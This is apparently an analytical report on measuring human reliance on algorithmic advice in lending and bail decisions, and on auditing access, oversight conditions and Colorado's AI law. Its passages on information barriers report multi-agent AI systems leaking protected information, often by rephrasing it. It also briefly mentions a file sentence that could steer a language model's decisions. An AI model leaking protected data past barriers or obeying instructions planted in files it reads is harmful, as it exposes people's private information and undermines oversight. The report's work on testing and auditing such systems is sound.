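An officer can make poor decisions because she follows the screener too often or because she follows it on the wrong files. In a 2024 paper, "A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance", Ziyang Guo and colleagues separate these two causes. They define reliance as how often a person follows the recommendation, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

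Suppose 40 of the 70 disagreements involve applicants with a long payment history, and the screener is right in 32 of them. The other 30 involve applicants with a short payment history, and the screener is right in 8 of those.

1. The ideal decision-maker follows the screener on long histories and overrides it on short ones, which gives 32 + 22 = 54 right answers.
2. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the screener 46 times, as the officer did, would follow it on all 40 long histories and 6 short ones. That gives 32 + 6 × 8/30 + 24 × 22/30 = 51.2 right answers on average.
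3. The officer gets 28 + 12 = 40 right.

Relying on the screener too often therefore loses her 54 − 51.2 = 2.8 right answers, while relying on it for the wrong files loses her 51.2 − 40 = 11.2. She would also have got 40 right by accepting every recommendation. She would gain little if her manager told her to trust the screener less, and much more if she learned that it is unreliable on short histories. The calculation depends on what the auditor thinks she could have noticed. If she couldn't see the length of the payment history, the ideal decision-maker shouldn't use it either.

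She may have abandoned the 18 correct answers because of automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output more weight than it deserves, even when other evidence contradicts it. But anyone who sensibly follows a mostly accurate adviser will sometimes adopt its errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists automation bias among the causes of overreliance, and describes the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations. To test for automation bias, the auditor could present the same recommendations to some officers as a computer's and to others as a colleague's. If officers follow the wrong ones more often when they think a computer made them, automation bias is a better explanation.

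### What recording a first answer changes

The switch fraction, the weight of advice and both relative measures require an answer recorded before the person sees the advice, while the agreement fraction and the count of incorrect advice followed don't. In ordinary work, the recommendation usually appears with the file, so there is no initial answer to record, and asking for one changes the task.

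The officer now has to read the file and reach a view before she sees the recommendation, so she may notice errors that she would otherwise miss. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used an early answer as one of several "cognitive forcing" devices, which make people think before they accept advice. Together, the devices reduced acceptance of incorrect advice. The officer may also be reluctant to abandon an answer she has already given. Either effect would make her look less reliant than she is in her daily work. But an invitation to revise can suggest that the auditor expects revisions, which would make her look more reliant.

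The auditor can measure the net effect that asking for a first answer has on a reviewer's reliance by asking for one on only a random half of the files. If her final answers match the recommendation 88% of the time in that half and 94% in the other, a test that asks for first answers probably understates her usual reliance.

People also change their minds without any advice, so on some files the auditor should withhold the recommendation and just ask the officer to look again. These second looks serve the same purpose as placebo edits in a replay.

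Even a careful experiment may be weak evidence of how people in a working institution use a system's output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI system. The most direct alternative is to experiment on real decisions by choosing at random who sees the advice.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment for release, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these results into a non-binding recommendation.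 The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*).

The researchers knew the recommendation even in the half of cases where commissioners had not seen it, so they could count how often commissioners' decisions matched it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives interim figures.

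| Decision | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners agreed with the assessment 69.9% of the time without seeing it, so an auditor who had only the last column might overestimate how much they relied on it. About 57% of cases would have matched even if the decisions and recommendations had been unrelated but made at the same rates. The rest of the agreement probably arose because commissioners and the assessment both responded to facts such as criminal history. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval about 2 to 10).

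The overall rate of cash bail was 25.2% when commissioners did not see the formula's recommendation and 25.6% when they did. An auditor who looked only at this rate would have wrongly concluded that the recommendation had no effect. When the formula recommended cash bail, commissioners imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. The increase and the decrease nearly cancelled out, though the decrease could be due to chance.

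The effects were larger for some groups of defendants. In the final results, for defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds in 58% of cases without the assessment and 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference.

Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity also apply here, with agreement as the outcome. Of the decisions that matched a recommendation the commissioner had seen, between 7% and 40% would have been different had the recommendation been hidden. So on average, a commissioner whose decision matched the recommendation would probably have made the same decision without seeing it.

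The trial measured the total effect of making the assessment available, some of which may have come through the lawyers, who could build their arguments on the scores. Commissioners also saw assessments in half of their cases, so they may have learned to guess the score from the criminal history in the other half. If so, the trial understates how much the assessment influenced them.

Measuring whether the reliance was warranted is harder, because nobody can observe what someone who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, which is why the officer's test used past loans. Randomisation partly solves the problem, because the two groups contain about the same share of people who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. If showing the assessment lowers by two percentage points the share who get a signature bond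 and commit no new crime, it must raise the share who get cash bail unnecessarily by the same amount.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare error rates and found that the recommendation didn't significantly improve commissioners' accuracy. Always following the recommendation tended to do worse than the commissioners' own judgement, mostly because it called for cash bail for more people who would not have offended. In the final results, 28% of people in the group with the assessment were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The commissioners relied modestly on the assessment, and Griffin and colleagues found that it neither helped nor harmed.

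The comparison ended when the county began providing the assessment in every eligible case where the defendant was in custody. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) gives the date as 3 January 2020. After that, an auditor measuring reliance would have no group without the assessment, and the pandemic soon made comparisons with earlier years difficult.

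### Scores that were wrong or changed

The Dane County researchers varied whether commissioners saw a score, but didn't change the score itself. A court can't ethically show false scores in real hearings, but software sometimes produces them by accident. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied such a case in a 2020 paper, "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop". Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, so they must have been using other information as well.

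That result rules out blind reliance, but the wrong scores may still have influenced the staff. An auditor would estimate how much by comparing cases that had the same correct score but different displayed scores. If staff investigated more often when the displayed score was higher, they probably relied on it. The comparison assumes that the fault affected cases at random. If it mostly affected families with missing records, staff may have been reacting to the missing records.

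A threshold can provide similar evidence. Suppose the lender's software recommends refusal for any credit score below 600. Applicants who score 599 and 601 are nearly identical, but they get opposite recommendations. If officers refuse 70% of applicants just below the threshold and 45% of those just above it, the recommendation probably raises refusals by about 25 percentage points for applicants near 600. This inference fails if something else changes at 600, such as a rule that a supervisor must approve any loan below it.

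A software update is useful too, if the auditor can run both versions on every file. Suppose the new version recommends refusal for some applicants whom the old version would have approved. Among such applicants, the refusal rate was 30% before the update and 48% after it. Among applicants for whom both versions agree, it rose from 40% to 43%. The estimated effect of the changed recommendation is 18 − 3 = 15 percentage points, provided both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite earlier studies that used thresholds and the gradual introduction of algorithms in this way.

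### How far trust tracks behaviour

Questionnaires are much cheaper than trials. On a trust scale, people rate how strongly they agree with statements about a system. Figliè and colleagues define intended reliance as a person's stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks, and they measured it in 134 industrial decision-makers who had used either a dashboard or a chatbot. Questionnaire answers can help compare two products, but they don't show whether anyone followed a particular piece of advice.

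Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared what people reported with what they did. Each of 208 participants assessed eight claims with help from a language model. The screen showed the model's verdict, its certainty and two documents that participants could open, and most participants also saw a written explanation. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research, then marked which information they had used. At the end they filled in a trust scale. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

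Participants who reported more trust used the verdict more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust therefore account for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation between people in how often they used the verdict. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, someone with above-average trust has about a 64% chance of above-average use, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour, because participants filled in the scale after the task, and some may have concluded that they trusted the system because they had just used it.

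The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict in each of the three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are hard to reconcile with a positive overall correlation, since the groups did not differ noticeably in trust or in use. The three correlations average −0.29, which is also the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so the paper may have assigned them to the wrong variable. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study and repeats these correlations without an explanation.

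That correlation of −0.29 means that people who reported using the documents more often tended to report less trust, but it doesn't show that reading the documents lowered their trust. One participant said distrust came first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Reported use also differs from access. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any, yet participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions.

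Studies disagree about whether people who trust a system check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) compared survey answers about trust with answers about checking chatbots' output and found a correlation of 0.01 (interval −0.15 to 0.17). This may differ from the −0.29 that Warren and colleagues found because the survey asked about general habits, while their study asked about decisions people had just made.

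Someone who checks a system's output may still rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Low trust doesn't rule out reliance either. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they found it socially easier to approach. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out a similar gap in chat logs, which record what users say next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide.

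### The limits of introspection

An auditor could instead ask the officer why she refused a particular applicant. In a 1977 paper, "Telling More Than We Can Know", the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't answer such questions accurately. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly.

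Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements and instead give plausible reasons. They supported this with cases in which outside observers, given only a description of the situation, gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If the officer says she refused because of the applicant's payment history, she may be reporting what usually justifies a refusal.

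The stockings study is weaker evidence about any individual shopper. If position had no effect, about 25% would have chosen the pair on the far right, so up to 25 of every 40 who did choose it may have been correct to deny that position mattered. None of them could compare their choice with the one they would have made had the pairs been in a different order. Similarly, an officer who always sees the recommendation can't compare their decision with the one they would have made without it.

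Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report more reliably on what they are thinking during a task than on their reasons afterwards. Warren and colleagues' pilot supports this. They asked five people to think aloud, and noticed that the first three often read the documents and ignored the model. They then changed the main question to whether to use the model's verdict, and added a five-minute time limit. The change means that the main experiment may overstate how much people would rely on the model if they only had to judge the claims.

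### From a group of decisions to a single one

An applicant will want to know whether the recommendation made a difference to her own refusal, and most of these measures describe only groups.

| Evidence | What it can establish about a group | What it can establish about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | How often decisions match, but not why | Very little |
| First and final answers | How often people move towards the advice under test conditions | Whether the answer changed after the person saw the advice |
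| Random display of the advice | The average effect of showing it | A range for the probability that it was pivotal |
| Wrong scores, thresholds and updates | The average effect on the affected cases, if nothing else differs | A range at most, and only for affected cases |
| Trust and intended reliance | How attitudes differ between people or systems | Almost nothing |
| Stated reasons | Which reasons people give | That the person knew of the advice, if they cite its content |

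A case from Dane County shows how little a stated reason adds to the evidence of reliance. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in which the commissioner said it was a close call and added, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." He clearly knew the recommendation, but he might have ordered the same bond without it. In the trial, when the formula recommended a signature bond, commissioners gave one in 89% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 85% if they didn't. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the recommendation was pivotal in only 4% to 17% of the signature bonds that followed it. The probability may well be higher in a close call, but we can't tell how much higher from the trial's averages.

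Recorded first answers are more useful for a single decision. If the officer wrote "refuse" before she saw the recommendation to refuse, the recommendation was probably not pivotal. If she wrote "approve" and then changed her answer, the recommendation may have been pivotal, or she may have noticed something on a second reading. The control files, in which the auditor withheld the recommendation and asked her to look again, help to separate these explanations. In the test of 200 loans, she switched in 66% of disagreements. Suppose she reversed 5% of comparable answers in the control files. Then the recommendation was pivotal in at least (66 − 5)/66 = 92% of her switches. If she reversed 40%, that minimum falls to 39%, and the auditor could no longer say that the recommendation probably changed her mind.

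## Auditing what access and working conditions made possible

Even with good control files, an auditor often can't establish what changed an officer's mind about one applicant. It may be easier to establish what could have changed the outcome. For example, an auditor might check whether the medical note could alter a refusal or reach the screener, and whether the officer could have approved a loan that the screener wanted to refuse. No established term covers these possibilities. "Enabled capacity" here means what access to a piece of information, or the conditions of a review, made it possible for the decision-maker to do, whether or not it happened.

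### The largest difference an item can make

Suppose the lender replaces its language model with a points system. A note about medical leave takes 5 points off an applicant's score, and the software refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant scores 560 with the note. Without it she would score 565 and still be refused, so her refusal did not rely on the note. But an applicant who would score 602 without the note scores 597 with it, and is refused because of it.

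The note's effect on this applicant's probability of refusal is 1 − 1 = 0. Its capacity to alter outcomes is the largest size that this effect reaches for any possible z, the rest of the case:

max over z of |P(refuse | do(note), z) − P(refuse | do(no note), z)|.

Here it is 1, because the note turns certain approval into certain refusal for anyone who would otherwise score 600 to 604.

Capacity is the maximum effect, so it is an upper bound on causal reliance in any single case. If the capacity is zero, no decision relied on the note, but even if it is 1, the note may not have decided any application so far.

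Auditors can also use capacity to find items whose effect is hidden by overdetermination. If a medical note and a missed payment are each enough for a refusal, the note has a capacity of 1, because it determines the outcome for every applicant without a missed payment.

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a measure called fairness spread that reflects how many people an item could affect, which a maximum doesn't show. It finds the largest difference the item can make for each combination of the other facts, then averages those differences, weighted by how common each combination is. If 3% of applicants would score 600 to 604 without a note, the note's fairness spread is 0.03. Vebman's measure of average reliance shrinks when fewer files contain a note, but fairness spread doesn't, as long as having a note is unrelated to the rest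 of the score. Fairness spread is therefore better suited to a rare item that badly affects the few people who have it.

With a points system, the auditor can read an item's capacity from the rules. With a more complicated system, replays can prove that an item has some capacity, since one file in which the note changes the refusal rate is enough. Proving that it has none requires analyzing the software itself, because the auditor may not have replayed the right file.

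*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to prove where an input can change the decision of a small network that reads tabular data. In its constructed example, a network makes credit decisions based on the applicant's age and the amount requested, on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis proves that age never changes the decision for requests below 0.54 but can change it for requests between 0.54 and 0.75. Larger requests are left unexamined because of limits on computation. If all amounts are equally common, age can therefore change the decision for at least 21% of requests. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes a comparable method for groups of decision trees. For a large language model, an auditor will probably have to search for cases where an input changes the decision,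 and may miss some.

The auditor also has to decide which cases count as possible. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) points out that classifiers with nearly identical predictions on realistic data can respond very differently to a change in one feature when the inputs are unrealistic. Language models make this problem worse. A file could contain the sentence "refuse anyone whose telephone number ends in 7", and a model that followed it would give the telephone number a capacity close to 1. If the maximum covers every conceivable file, almost any item will appear highly influential. An auditor should therefore limit the search to files that the lender could plausibly receive, and report that limit with the result.

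### Whether the item could reach the decision

If no path leads from an item to a decision, changing the item can't change the decision. Computer scientists who study security call this property noninterference. Teuber and Beckert define it for a program P that receives a protected input g and other inputs u:

P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u.

A protected input can have a capacity of zero, meaning that it has no effect on the output, even if the program reads it. German employers deduct wage tax from salaries, and the government publishes a program of about 1,500 lines to calculate it. The program needs to know an employee's religion because it also calculates church tax. Teuber and Beckert wanted to know whether religion could affect the wage tax too, perhaps through a programming error. They couldn't test every combination of inputs, since the program has 35 and 21 of them can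 be any whole number. They ran an automated analysis of the code for the years 2015 to 2023, which showed that religion had no effect on the wage tax. The program's access to employees' religion was therefore harmless, and an auditor would have been wrong to object to the program for that access alone.

Sometimes the rules allow an item to matter in limited circumstances. In another of Teuber and Beckert's examples, a lender requires a higher credit score from applicants close to retirement. The auditor can list the cases in which age may matter and prove that it matters in no others. Anyone who thinks the exception is unjustified can then see its extent.

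Many organisations rely on information barriers to keep certain information from the decision-maker. The lender might store medical letters in a system that the screener can't search. Such barriers are especially important in financial trading, where US law on insider trading can depend on what a trader was aware of. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes a company with two software agents. One can read confidential documents about a deal, and the other can send messages to the trading desk. The rules permit each action, so checking each permission separately reveals no violation. The barrier fails if anything derived from the documents ends up in a message to the desk.

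To test the lender's barrier, an auditor could take these steps:

1. List every route from the medical letters to the screener, including summaries, search indexes, shared memory and staff who use both systems.
2. Place a unique marker, such as an invented reference number, in a letter behind the barrier, and search for it in everything that the screener receives and produces. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses newly generated markers for this purpose, so that a model can't have learned them in training, and compares each test with a control that has no marker.
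3. Place a second marker where the screener is allowed to read it. If the search doesn't find this one, it probably wouldn't have found a leak either.
4. Replace the letters behind the barrier with neutral ones and rerun the decisions. If refusal rates move further than they do with placebo edits, information is getting through.

Step 4 matters because a model may pass on the content of a letter without the marker. In tests of multi-agent systems, *AgentLeak* (2026) found that exact copies of markers made up only 8% of the privacy violations it detected. In 184 cases, a model had rephrased the sensitive information, for example by writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code.

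Barriers can also leak and reduce how many tasks agents complete. *AgentLeak* tested a filter that removed protected details from messages between agents and from their memory. The filter reduced leaks through those channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the agents completed 73.9% of their tasks instead of 78.6%. Even if no marker crosses a barrier in 300 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

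Completely blocking access to a feature doesn't prevent the use of a proxy for it. *CAFÉ* (2025), on testing whether a model has "unlearned" a feature, notes that the feature's influence can persist through the variables it affects.

Teuber and Beckert compare two lending programs to show how misleading a successful barrier can be. The first uses only a credit score. The second also uses age, requiring higher scores from older applicants. Only the first satisfies noninterference. But their invented causal model assumes that older people tend to live in areas that raise their credit scores. In that model, moving applicants across the relevant age boundary would change the outcome for 27% of them under the first program and 23% under the second. The second program's stricter requirement for older applicants partly offsets the advantage they get from their addresses.

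### Whether the reviewer could have decided otherwise

The loan officer's review raises a similar question about a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a reviewer who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. The officer is a gate if no refusal takes effect until she approves it, and a switch if refusals go out unless she stops them.

When an overseer who acts as a switch watches a sound refusal go out and does nothing, she makes no difference to it. Baum and Laux argue that her watching can still be worthwhile, because she would have stopped an unsound one. An auditor therefore can't judge her work from the refusals she rightly left alone. When an overseer acts as a gate, every refusal needs her approval, but that approval protects nobody if she approves everything without looking.

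Several frameworks list what a reviewer needs to stop an unsound decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring from intervention. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at the time.

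*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds indicators that an auditor can check. The paper is about software security, but most of the indicators apply easily to lending.

| Condition | What the officer needs | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to overrule the screener and a working way to do so | Whether an override succeeds in a drill, and how long it takes |
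| Competence | The ability to judge a file without the screener | How many planted errors she catches unaided |
| Time | At least as long as a competent review takes | Typical review times and the length of her queue |
| Information | The evidence, the screener's uncertainty and the lender's rules | Whether any of these are missing from the records of her decisions |

Time is often the easiest condition to check. Suppose the officer reviews 90 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her five minutes for each. If a competent review takes 12 minutes, she can't have properly reviewed more than 37, whatever authority she had. Faas and colleagues asked people with relevant expertise to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, and gave them 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this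 ineffective and frustrating.

A reviewer with the same ability can catch many more errors when it is allowed more checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in a draft and could look up only a limited number of the figures. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each rate comes from only 25 drafts with errors, and human reviewers may behave differently.

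More information doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more capable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who read a detailed display of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. So an officer's confidence in her reviews is poor evidence that she can do them well.

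These conditions are reasonable, but the evidence for them as a set is limited. Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study what people do in real workplaces. It is also unclear whether willingness belongs on the list. An officer who could overrule the screener but never would may meet every condition in the table if willingness is left out, but she doesn't qualify as an effective reviewer if it is included.

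### Records of the power to intervene

After a complaint, the auditor may have to reconstruct the officer's position from records. Janssen proposes that a record is good enough to answer a factual question only if the answer depends on what the record contains. For questions such as whether a person could have intervened, Janssen argues that the record must classify events in the terms the question uses and include the relationships between events that determine the answer.

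Suppose the lender's log shows that the screener refused the application at 13:20, that the refusal letter went out at 14:02 and that the system's rules permitted both actions. The officer may have had the power to stop the letter during those 42 minutes, or her permission to overrule the screener may have expired the day before. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from it which was true.

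To settle whether the officer could have stopped the refusal, the record must show who had the authority to stop it, when that authority was valid, and how long that person had before the refusal took effect. The auditor should also check what else was in the officer's queue. With 20 other refusals due to go out in the same 42 minutes, she had an average of two minutes for each of the 21.

Janssen claims only that a record needs these contents, and accepts that a record with all of them may still be false or incomplete. Such a record also won't show whether the officer was competent. The argument is nearly true by definition, since nobody can use a log to answer a question that depends on facts it leaves out. Whether ordinary logs leave out these facts is an empirical question. When the report appeared, Janssen had designed but not run an experiment in which experts would try to answer such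 questions from three kinds of record.

Janssen applies the criterion to the EU's AI Act and argues that a log, even a tamper-proof one, might satisfy part of the Act's duty to record events without providing any evidence that effective human oversight was possible.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

A seeded-error test directly measures whether reviewers can catch mistakes. The auditor takes old files where the right decision is clear, attaches wrong recommendations to them and mixes them into the officers' normal work. The lender intercepts the results so that no real applicant is affected.

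Suppose the officers catch 6 of 40 planted errors in normal work, or 15%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 29%. The auditor then gives them 40 comparable errors and tells them to look for mistakes. They catch 32, or 80%, with an interval of about 65% to 90%. The officers evidently could catch most of these errors but didn't in normal work.

The first round measures how much the officers relied on incorrect advice, but only the second shows whether they could have done better. If they had caught only 8 of the 40 errors when told to look for them, more effort would probably not have helped much. The lender would then have made them responsible for errors they mostly couldn't catch, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control.

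The comparison depends on keeping the other conditions the same. If the officers spend five minutes on each file in normal work but get twelve in the second round, they may catch more errors because they have more time. The auditor could then conclude that they are competent, but not that they could have caught these errors under their usual workload. The auditor should also assign the errors to the two rounds at random, in case one set is easier to catch.

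A reviewer's catch rate means little without their false-alarm rate. An officer who overrules 80% of all recommendations will catch about 80% of the errors without reading anything. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points away from the right rating and 55% of those that were four points away. An auditor who plants only glaring errors will therefore overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in general.

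Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings about as often after planted errors (21%) as after correct ratings (17%). Keeping one's own rating can be the right response to an error, so an auditor should record separately whether the officer noticed a problem and whether she changed the decision.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than a system's own errors. To check this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses. If the officers miss 40% of the screener's own errors and 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 2, and a test with planted errors overstates how well they catch the screener's own. The screener's own errors might be harder to catch because they come with plausible explanations. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will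 be higher for people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own view, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Using capacity in place of reliance

Audits of capacity often take less work than proving reliance case by case. One test of a barrier can cover every decision made while the barrier stays the same, whereas a replay covers only one file. The lender can also run these tests before it refuses anyone. By the time an auditor has enough refusals to measure reliance, some applicants may already have lost loans they should have got.

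Evidence of capacity is also harder to deny afterwards. An officer may sincerely claim that she considered every file carefully, and an auditor can rarely disprove a claim about her own thinking. But 90 reviews of 12 minutes each take 18 hours, so she can't have carefully considered all 90 refusals in one day.

The main weakness is that capacity gives only an upper bound on reliance. The note that lowers a score by 5 points could decide some applications, but it didn't decide the one that scored 560. An applicant who wants compensation for a refusal will usually need to know what happened in her own case. If the lender could have used her medical note, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the note caused the refusal.

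A rule against capacity can also do harm. In an example that Teuber and Beckert adapt from earlier work, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggressiveness. It can observe engine power, which in their invented model equals 8 times aggressiveness, plus 3 for one gender. An insurer that knows a driver's gender can subtract the 3 points and work out the aggressiveness exactly. A barrier that keeps gender out of the calculation, leaving only engine power, causes gender to influence the premium decision, and a change of gender would then change that decision for 36% of drivers.

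Audits of working conditions have the opposite problem, because they can reward reviewers who could object but never do. In Ghanem's view, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This is a useful check, but only with enough cases. If 2% of the screener's refusals are wrong, there is a 36% chance that 50 refusals include no errors, so an officer who approved all 50 may have read every one. With 500 refusals, the chance of no errors is about 1 in 25,000, so an officer who has never overruled the screener has almost certainly let a mistake through.

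## What legal rules require an auditor to prove

Laws differ in what an auditor must prove about a loan refusal. Some apply to a lender if a score could have changed the outcome, some require proof that it did, and others depend on what the decision-maker knew at the time. The same replay can therefore be decisive under one statute and almost irrelevant under another.

### What a score could do and what it did

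Colorado has legislated both a capacity test and an actual-effect test. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. The Act defined this as a factor that is generated by an AI system, assists in making the decision and is "capable of altering the outcome". An auditor could prove this capability with one realistic file in which the score changed the result, without examining any actual refusal. To disprove it, a lender had to show that the score would not change the result in any realistic file.

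The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaces that Act for decisions made from 1 January 2027. It applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, which means that the tool's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. An auditor now needs evidence about the lender's actual decisions, such as a comparison of officers' decisions with and without the recommendation.

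The difference between the two Acts may be smaller than it looks. The new definition's list of ways to affect an outcome ends with "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". An officer who sees a low score and then spends two minutes on a file instead of ten has made the decision differently, even if she would have refused the loan anyway. Read literally, the definition might cover this case. It also leaves open whether the output must have been pivotal or need only have changed the probability of refusal.

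The state attorney general can clarify the definition, and first proposed to do so with a presumption. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), unless the lender proves otherwise, a score or recommendation counts as influential if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it (or someone used it to screen what she saw), and the outcome is consistent with it. In this report's terms, an auditor has to show recorded access and agreement.

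In the Dane County trial, commissioners saw a recommendation and decided in line with it in 716 cases, but only 7% to 40% of those decisions would have been different had the recommendation been hidden. Presuming that the recommendation caused these decisions would therefore usually be wrong. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who has to produce evidence, because the lender can test its own process and the applicant can't.

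The August proposal offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under the first, only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact is de minimis. Under the second, a factor can be de minimis because other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". If the recommendation raises the refusal rate by 15 percentage points and a poor payment history raises it by 44, the recommendation is clearly more than trivial, but the lender could argue that it is de minimis under the second definition.

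The two versions also differ in the evidence that would rebut the presumption, and some of this evidence is much better than the rest.

| Evidence offered by the lender | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The officer recorded her judgement before the recommendation was available | The recommendation did not cause that judgement | Whether she later changed it |
| She never viewed the recommendation | She did not read and follow it | Whether software had used it to choose what she saw |
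| She decided against the recommendation | She did not follow it | Whether it influenced her in another way |
| A documented cut-off, applied consistently, required refusal | The recommendation was probably not pivotal | Whether it would have been enough without the cut-off |
| She had authority, expertise and other evidence that supported refusal | She could have decided independently | Whether she did |

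The last row comes from the second version and is evidence of capacity, although the statute is about effect.

An interim draft in October combined much of this evidence. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), it also made relevant whether internal materials include instructions for staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that the decision-maker couldn't reasonably review. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which the presumption applies to a tool that scores candidates for promotion, even if the manager interviews every candidate and reviews their files. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that a main dispute at the public hearing was over cases in which the tool and an independent reviewer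 reach the same result.

The department adopted final rules in November 2026. As Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) summarises them, an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if it filters or organises the information she considers, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection.

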